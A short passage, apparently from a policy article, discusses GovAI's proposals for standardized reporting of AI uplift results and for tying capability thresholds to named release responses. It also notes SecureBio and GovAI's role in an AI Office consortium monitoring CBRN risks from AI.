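GovAI also wants providers to report uplift in a standard format. If one hypothetical model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10% and another raises it from 40% to 60%, the first has the larger ratio (2 compared with 1.5) and the second has the larger gain in percentage points (20 compared with 5). Each developer could choose the measure that makes its model look safer. A format that required the success rates of novices with and without the model, the number of participants and the uncertainty would prevent this.

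Linking each capability threshold to a named response is the recommendation most relevant to release decisions. For example, a provider might commit to restricting virology questions to vetted users once a model reaches a certain level. Outsiders could then check whether it had done so. But the threshold has to be clear, because a provider can't tell whether the response is due if it can't say whether its model has passed CB-1. The provider would also need to publish the test result that triggers the response, or commit to acting when it can no longer rule the capability out.

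SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it and GovAI belong to a consortium that the AI Office chose to help it monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Both groups know the practical problems well, but they also have an interest in how Europe settles these questions, because stricter evaluation rules could bring them more work.
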